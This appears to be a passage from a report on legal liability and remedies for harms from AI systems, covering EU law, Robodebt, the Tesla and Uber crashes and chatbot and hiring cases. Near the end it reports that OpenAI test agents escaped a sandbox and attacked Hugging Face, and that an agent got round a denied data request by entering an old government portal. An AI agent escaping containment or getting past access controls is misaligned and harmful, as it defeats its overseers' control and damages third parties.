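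Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of a listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and affect a person's health, safety or fundamental rights in a way that person considers harmful. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

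Article 86 would matter most to the 30 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read. If she rejected one of them partly because of a low score, the decision would probably count legally as a person's, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not apply. The 570 whose rejections went out overnight can already rely on the GDPR. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. That seems fair for fully automated decisions, but less so when a recruiter reads a CV after seeing its score.

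In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants the explanation to be detailed enough for people to spot a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to an authority. It also proposes that deployers explain significant decisions without being asked and give reasons if they refuse to. The current text of Article 86 requires neither, so the planner would have to know that she could ask for an explanation.

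### Getting the result changed

An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't give a rejected job applicant the right to a new decision. Article 22 of the GDPR lets her contest an automated rejection if the company relied on a contract or her consent to automate it. If the company had neither basis, she can argue that it should not have automated the rejection.

A successful challenge may also come too late. If the company fills the post in three weeks and takes a month to answer her, even a sympathetic reviewer can only offer to consider her next time. The company could keep one interview slot open for people who challenge a rejection.

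| What the planner wants | Legal basis | Can she use it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| To learn that the tool decided alone | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Yes |
| To learn that AI assisted a person's decision | AI Act, Article 26 | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| An explanation of an automated decision | GDPR, Article 15 | Yes |
| An explanation where a person also took part | AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
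| Human review of an automated decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes |
| An investigation of her data protection complaint | GDPR, Article 77 | Yes |
| An investigation of a breach of the AI Act | AI Act, Article 85 | Yes on paper, but the duties for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027 |

It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 is available yet. The Omnibus delays the classification of high-risk systems and the duties attached to them, but not the chapter containing Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that the right is available now. A company could reply that no hiring tool counts as high-risk until the classification rule applies, and this seems the stronger reading. No court appears to have decided the point.

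Some people could wait longer because the exemption for older systems whose design hasn't changed significantly also covers later copies of the same version. An applicant rejected in 2029 by a tool first sold before December 2027 might have no right under Article 86. The vendor could lose the exemption by switching to a new model if an authority considered that a significant change.

To use the right to complain, a person also needs an authority that can receive the complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported last summer that, a year after the deadline, several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. For now, the planner's best option is probably to complain to her national data protection authority.

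### Robodebt

The planner doesn't have to prove that she deserved the job before the company explains its decision, but Australians who received a "Robodebt" notice had to disprove a debt that the government had calculated for them. An overview by Australia's financial supervisor, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), explains that the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the scheme issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

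The fault was in "income averaging", which spread a year's earnings evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a cleaner earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Her tax return shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed.

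13 × A$450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone with steady earnings, but people who claim benefits for part of a year have often just lost or found work. So the method was least reliable for many of the people the scheme targeted.

To disprove the debt, the cleaner would need payslips showing when she earned the money, perhaps from an employer that had closed five years earlier. She needed the department to prove the debt before demanding payment. A better explanation of the software would not have solved her problem, because anyone could have reproduced the calculation by hand.

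From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The counts may cover different groups, and the Prime Minister, who gave the highest one, blamed the previous government in the same statement.

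Many people challenged their debts successfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-tier decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could keep using the same calculation on others. Several inquiries by regulators and oversight agencies also failed to stop the scheme.

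The scheme ended after a challenge in the Federal Court, which ruled it unlawful in 2019. The following year, the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, The New Daily reports. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that the government also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging that year. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for about three more years.

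The Royal Commission, which began work in August 2022, heard from 115 witnesses, including officials whom it could compel to explain themselves in public. In July 2023 it called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in a sealed chapter recommended civil or criminal proceedings against several people, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). It had also heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. A tribunal deciding whether one cleaner owed A$5,850 would have had little reason to look for that evidence.

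### One complaint or many

The small sums also discouraged people from going to court alone. The A$750 million comes to about A$2,000 for each person who paid, probably less than a lawyer would have cost. A class action made the case worth bringing by sharing the cost among everyone affected.

In hiring, the main obstacle is that a single applicant can't see a pattern in the tool's decisions. Suppose a regulator obtains the results for 2,200 suitable applicants. The tool rejected 60 of the 200 with career gaps (30 per cent) and 200 of the 2,000 without (10 per cent). The true rate for people with gaps is probably between 24 and 37 per cent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The planner's file would contain only one of those 60 rejections.

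Applicants could detect bias by pooling their answers. If 40 people with career gaps each asked how they would have scored without one, and most of the answers were about nine points higher than their actual scores, they would have good evidence of a bias without seeing anyone else's CV. They would first have to find one another, perhaps through a trade union or campaign group. The GDPR also allows a non-profit organisation to complain on behalf of a person who authorises it.

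Authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand more. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as the Omnibus amended it, they can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the vendor or the company if necessary. An equality body could then compare thousands of results or test the tool. Much of that documentation won't be compulsory for hiring tools until December 2027.

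The EU's rules on collective consumer actions have also covered breaches of the AI Act since 27 July 2026. A consumer group could use them on behalf of borrowers whom a credit-scoring system treated unlawfully. Job applicants may not count as consumers, so the planner might not benefit.

A US case has reached further up the supply chain, to a software vendor. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed with a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. The court has not found that the software discriminated, but it could examine a fault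 that affects applicants to many employers, each of which sees only its own rejections.

Collective challenges, however, are too slow to get the planner an interview this month. An individual review may be the only remedy that comes in time, and it can use facts missing from any database, such as her reason for leaving work. It can also provide the first evidence for an investigation. An organisation has to connect individual reviews to investigations, for example by counting successful challenges by cause and rechecking all similar cases after losing a handful for the same reason. If the Australian department had been required to do this with its tribunal defeats, it would have had to defend the practice of income averaging instead of cancelling one debt at a time.

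## Who is liable when a harm occurs

A successful challenge may get the freight planner a second look at her CV, but it doesn't replace the salary she missed in the meantime. To recover money, she needs a legal rule that makes someone pay. Most legal systems offer three main routes, and a claimant has to prove something different for each.

### Three routes to compensation

The law often treats injuries differently from financial losses like the planner's, so the second invented case involves an injury. The logistics company uses driverless forklifts in its warehouse. A supervisor watches eight of them on a screen and can stop any of them. One evening, a forklift fails to recognise a visiting courier and breaks his leg, which costs him €60,000 in medical bills and lost earnings.

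| Route | What the courier has to prove | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused his injury | The careless person or firm |
| Product liability | The forklift was defective, and the defect caused his injury | The manufacturer, and sometimes other suppliers |
| Liability for another's acts | An employee or agent wrongfully injured him while doing their job | The employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong |

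In a fault claim, the courier might argue that eight forklifts are too many for one person to watch. Courts generally weigh the burden of a precaution against how likely and how serious the harm is. Blycha and colleagues argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. A company that knows driverless vehicles sometimes hit people therefore can't excuse itself by saying nobody could have predicted that the software would mistake a courier for a pallet.

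Causation can be harder to prove. If the supervisor had only a fifth of a second's warning from the forklift, she would have reacted too late even if she had been watching only one machine. So even if the company was careless, its carelessness might not have caused the injury.

The third route, vicarious liability, works if the supervisor was chatting to a colleague and ignored a clear warning, but not if she did everything right, because a forklift can't commit a legal wrong for which its owner could be liable. Some lawyers would treat an AI system like a human agent or a tool. Reed and colleagues caution that legal responsibility for either depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took.

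### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability does not depend on whether anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It replaces a 1985 directive that left this unclear. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a forklift sold in November 2026 generally stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2029.

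A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter for this defence.

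#### Evidence and presumptions

The courier still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the forklift was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the forklift did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

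Sometimes the courier obtains the evidence, but it is too technical to settle the matter. If proof remains excessively difficult for him, he need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. This rule could matter a great deal for machine learning. An expert might show that the vision software often misses people in dark clothing but be unable to prove that it missed the courier for that reason.

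#### Several liable firms

Suppose one firm made a forklift, another made its vision software, and a court finds both liable for a courier's €60,000 loss. The courier can claim the full amount from either firm. If he collects it from the forklift maker, and the software firm was 70 per cent responsible, the maker can try to recover €42,000 from the software firm. If the software firm is bankrupt, the maker bears that loss, which would fall on the courier without joint liability.

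The supervisor's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturers owe the courier, but the courier's own carelessness could, for instance if he had stepped over a barrier. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to exclude their liability to an injured person, though firms can agree among themselves who bears the cost. For example, a large manufacturer may waive its right to recover money from a small software supplier.

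For a product from outside the EU, the courier can usually claim against the importer. If he can't identify a responsible firm in the EU, he can ask the distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. A developer that gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds the software into a forklift is liable for the resulting product.

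#### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The planner therefore couldn't use it to claim for her lost salary, even with a complete record of the tool's bias. The logistics company couldn't use it to claim for damaged shelves, because only natural persons can claim and property used exclusively for work is excluded.

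Member states have to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill for this in December 2025. The rules will vary between states, because national law decides whether people can claim for pain and suffering, and states may restrict the defence based on the scientific knowledge of the time. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private manufacturer. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the state might owe compensation.

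### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims for harms outside product liability, including some claims for discrimination. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

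The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. Courts could also have presumed causation. Suppose the planner proved that the company had ignored the vendor's instructions to monitor the tool, that this had probably influenced her score, and that the score had led to her rejection. Under certain conditions, the court would have presumed that the company's fault had caused the tool's output, unless the company disproved it.

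The preamble limited this help to cases where no human judgement came between the output and the harm. If the recruiter had rejected the planner herself after reading the CV and the score, the claim would have fallen outside the proposal, on the theory that a human act is easy enough to trace. The company could therefore have avoided the presumption by having a person confirm each rejection, however little she knew about the tool. Applicants lost a useful aid to proof when the proposal was withdrawn, but it would also have rewarded companies for token review.

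The planner could also bring a claim under EU discrimination law. If she showed facts suggesting that marking down career gaps particularly disadvantages women, the company would have to prove that it had not discriminated unlawfully. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, unless the company proves that it was in no way responsible. In both cases, she would first need evidence that a single applicant rarely has.

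### When the nearest person takes the blame

If one person was watching the system when the harm occurred, people may blame her alone. She is then in the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier, where blaming the operator protects the technology and the firm behind it. Madeleine Elish, the anthropologist who coined the term, gives the example of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the aircraft's sensors iced over, and the confused crew then failed to control the aircraft. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's idea to warn lawmakers against unproductive "scapegoating" of people whose set-up gave them little control.

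The best-known test case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. The car warned its driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

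US accident investigators had named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

The criminal outcome fits Elish's account, since the only person convicted was the one at the wheel. She was more than a scapegoat, because her job was to watch the road and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But it was Uber that settled with members of Herzberg's family, within two weeks and for an undisclosed sum. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone can take the punishment and the public blame while the company still pays.

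#### The human as a legal shield

In civil law, the concern is that the company won't pay either. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, distinguishes three reasons for putting a person in the loop: the system may need one to work, the person may reduce risk by supervising it, or the person may legally protect the firm that built it. Manufacturers have long defended themselves by pointing to the user's mistakes. Under many US rules, this defence reduces the damages an injured user can recover, and in some states it can bar them entirely. Tschider argues that having people supervise AI gives manufacturers many more chances to use this defence.

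Contracts can have a similar effect. The forklift maker's terms might require the logistics company to supervise every machine "at all times" and to reimburse the maker for any claim. A company that agreed to this would bear the cost of a software fault it had no way to find. The new EU Directive would stop the maker from using those terms against the courier, but not necessarily against the company.

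Tschider proposes moving liability to the "humans outside the loop", meaning those who design, test and govern the system. She would combine regulation with a right for injured people to sue. Moving liability this way fits the evidence that reviewers often can't compensate for poor design, but it would need an exception for operators who ignore a warning they had time to act on. Otherwise, the developer could be held liable for a deployer's carelessness.

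#### Tying fault to real control

Before deciding whether an operator was at fault, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta would ask whether the operator had a material capacity to control the process and whether the operator used it. Her four conditions are access to relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. Her paper compares Spanish and French law, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026).

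The warehouse supervisor might meet the first two conditions but not the last. She can see the forklifts and knows they sometimes fail to detect people, but with eight on the screen she can't reach the right button in time. Under this test, her name on the shift record would count for little. The four conditions partly match those of Sterz and colleagues for effective oversight, though none of them expressly covers fatigue or a bonus for not stopping the machines.

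Silva Urdaneta adds two limits. Poor oversight doesn't establish liability by itself, because the claimant still has to prove causation. Where the outcome would have been uncertain anyway, a court might compensate for the loss of a chance. Suppose that a recruiter with real control would have had a 40 per cent chance of reopening the planner's application, each of the 30 people interviewed had an equal chance of the job, and the job was worth €45,000 more to the planner than the work she found instead. Her lost chance would be worth

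0.4 × 1/30 × €45,000 = €600.

An operator's lack of control doesn't automatically make the deployer or provider liable. The court has to find out who controlled the relevant technical, organisational and decision-making conditions. This is fairer than automatically shifting blame from the operator to someone else, but a claimant may show that the operator wasn't at fault and then fail to prove that anyone else was. On this view, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are possible evidence of what reasonable care requires, but not every breach is grounds for compensation.

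### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, which made the Autopilot driver-assistance system he was using. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent to look for a phone he had dropped and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

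The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they also called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car then on the market could have prevented it. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

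The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives the amounts Tesla has to pay. The full damages for Benavides in the table are Tesla's payment divided by 0.33.

| | Full damages | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
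| Benavides' estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Total compensation | About $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and the jury imposed them on Tesla alone. They make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million total, so that figure reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct more than Tesla's share of the blame. Tesla argued that Florida law caps them at three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. It also asked the judge to remove the punitive damages and reduce the compensation, which together would have left it paying about $23 million.

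Under the EU's new Directive, by contrast, a manufacturer found liable would owe the victims the full compensation, here about $129 million, and would then have to recover the driver's share from him. The final bill would have been smaller, because the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame the human more than the machine and still make the manufacturer pay, but the plaintiffs were bystanders. As Marquette Law School points out, most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most US states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have recovered nothing. The shield Tschider describes therefore still largely protects manufacturers from claims by the person who was supposed to be supervising.

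In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce support Tesla and argue that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported that Tesla was again urging the court to set aside the verdict.

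Tesla's strongest argument is that if a safety feature saves many careful drivers but encourages a few reckless ones, making the manufacturer pay for the reckless ones could discourage it from offering the feature. But the plaintiffs' theory leaves room for such features, because they objected to where Autopilot could operate and how poorly it monitored the driver. Jalopnik reports that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict, so the case has already affected who pays, whatever happens on appeal.

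### An airline's chatbot and a vendor's hiring tool

Two smaller rulings concern software that gave information or made decisions. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

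Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. In February 2024, it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but under its reasoning, a company can't avoid liability by blaming its chatbot or by expecting customers to check the chatbot's answers.

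A principal is usually liable for what an agent does on the principal's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring case from the previous section, Mobley seeks to hold the software vendor itself liable as the employers' agent. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of the traditional work of hiring to Workday by letting it decide which applicants to reject. He said one rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

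When she let the claim proceed, the judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by its own criteria. On that reasoning, a vendor faces more legal risk if its tool decides which applicants advance, so it has a reason to leave the decision to the employer's recruiter. This could improve oversight if the recruiter gains a real choice, or recreate the moral crumple zone if the vendor only adds a confirmation button.

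### Who has answered for OpenAI's agents

An AI agent can do harm that nobody intended, approved or saw. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents.

California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It says OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and misled people about their safety. These claims don't depend on showing that a particular employee caused the attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in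 a flawed environment. This is in effect the same argument Blycha and colleagues make, that an agent's unpredictable behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk.

According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for the company. The court orders matter more, since Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the suit as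 an effort to make OpenAI change its business practices. None of these remedies would award damages to Hugging Face.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the California attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If other labs share the problem, that might support rules for the whole industry, but it isn't a defence to a claim that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on the allegations.

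In Australia, OpenAI has had to explain an intrusion by one of its agents but has not had to pay for it. In June 2026, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when a government system denied it access to some data. It then entered an old portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and copied non-public statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a general address. The government believes that the agent didn't access personal information.

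In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the incident should not have happened and that the company had not responded well enough. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same report states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI isn't expected to face consequences.

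On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including mandatory reporting and a new regulator with powers to impose penalties. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version could make the company liable without prosecutors having to find an employee who meant the agent to break in. Its effect would depend on whether courts accept extensive written procedures as a defence or ask whether anyone was able to stop the agent.

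### Paying without finding a culprit

Lawmakers can also impose strict liability, which makes whoever runs a risky activity pay for the harm it causes, even without fault or a defect. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission didn't include strict liability in its 2022 proposal.

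UK law on self-driving vehicles comes close to this. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in a sensor, an update or the driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will also protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives itself. It would not protect someone testing a car without that authorisation, as Vasquez was, but an ordinary owner would no longer be the obvious person to prosecute.

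Insurance could be quite affordable for the logistics company. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 driverless forklifts, which cause an average of five serious injuries a year at €60,000 each. The expected cost is €300,000 a year, or €300 per forklift, before the insurer's costs and profit. If the injuries are independent, there would rarely be more than ten in a year. But if one faulty update affects every forklift on the same day, there could be fifty, at a cost of €3 million. Insurers find such linked losses hard to price, and many AI products could fail together because they share a few underlying models. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so a company's ordinary policy may no longer cover this risk.

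Blycha and colleagues also worry that strict liability could deter firms from using agents if they can't insure against the risk or otherwise manage it. They add that courts may struggle to identify which company an agent was acting for. A compulsory fund could pay victims in such cases, and the EU Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover damages because no liable firm exists or the firm is insolvent. The drawback is that careful firms would pay for harm caused by careless ones.

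Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Insurers can limit this by leaving part of each loss with the firm and by charging less where oversight works. For the forklifts, an insurer could measure how long supervisors take to stop a machine in an unannounced test. It could ask an employer with a hiring tool how many planted errors its recruiters catch. Basing premiums on these results would give a finance director a reason to pay for better oversight, provided the insurer checks the figures and doesn't just accept a statement that a human is in the loop.

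The most serious objection is that a quick payment can end the search for what went wrong. The courier might take €60,000 without learning why the forklift failed to detect him, and the next courier would face the same software. A strict liability scheme could require the insurer to report the cause of each accident to a regulator before closing the claim. Even so, it would suit physical injuries better than unfair rejections. An accident victim knows he is injured and can prove it with a doctor's report, whereas the planner would first have to show that her rejection was a harm.
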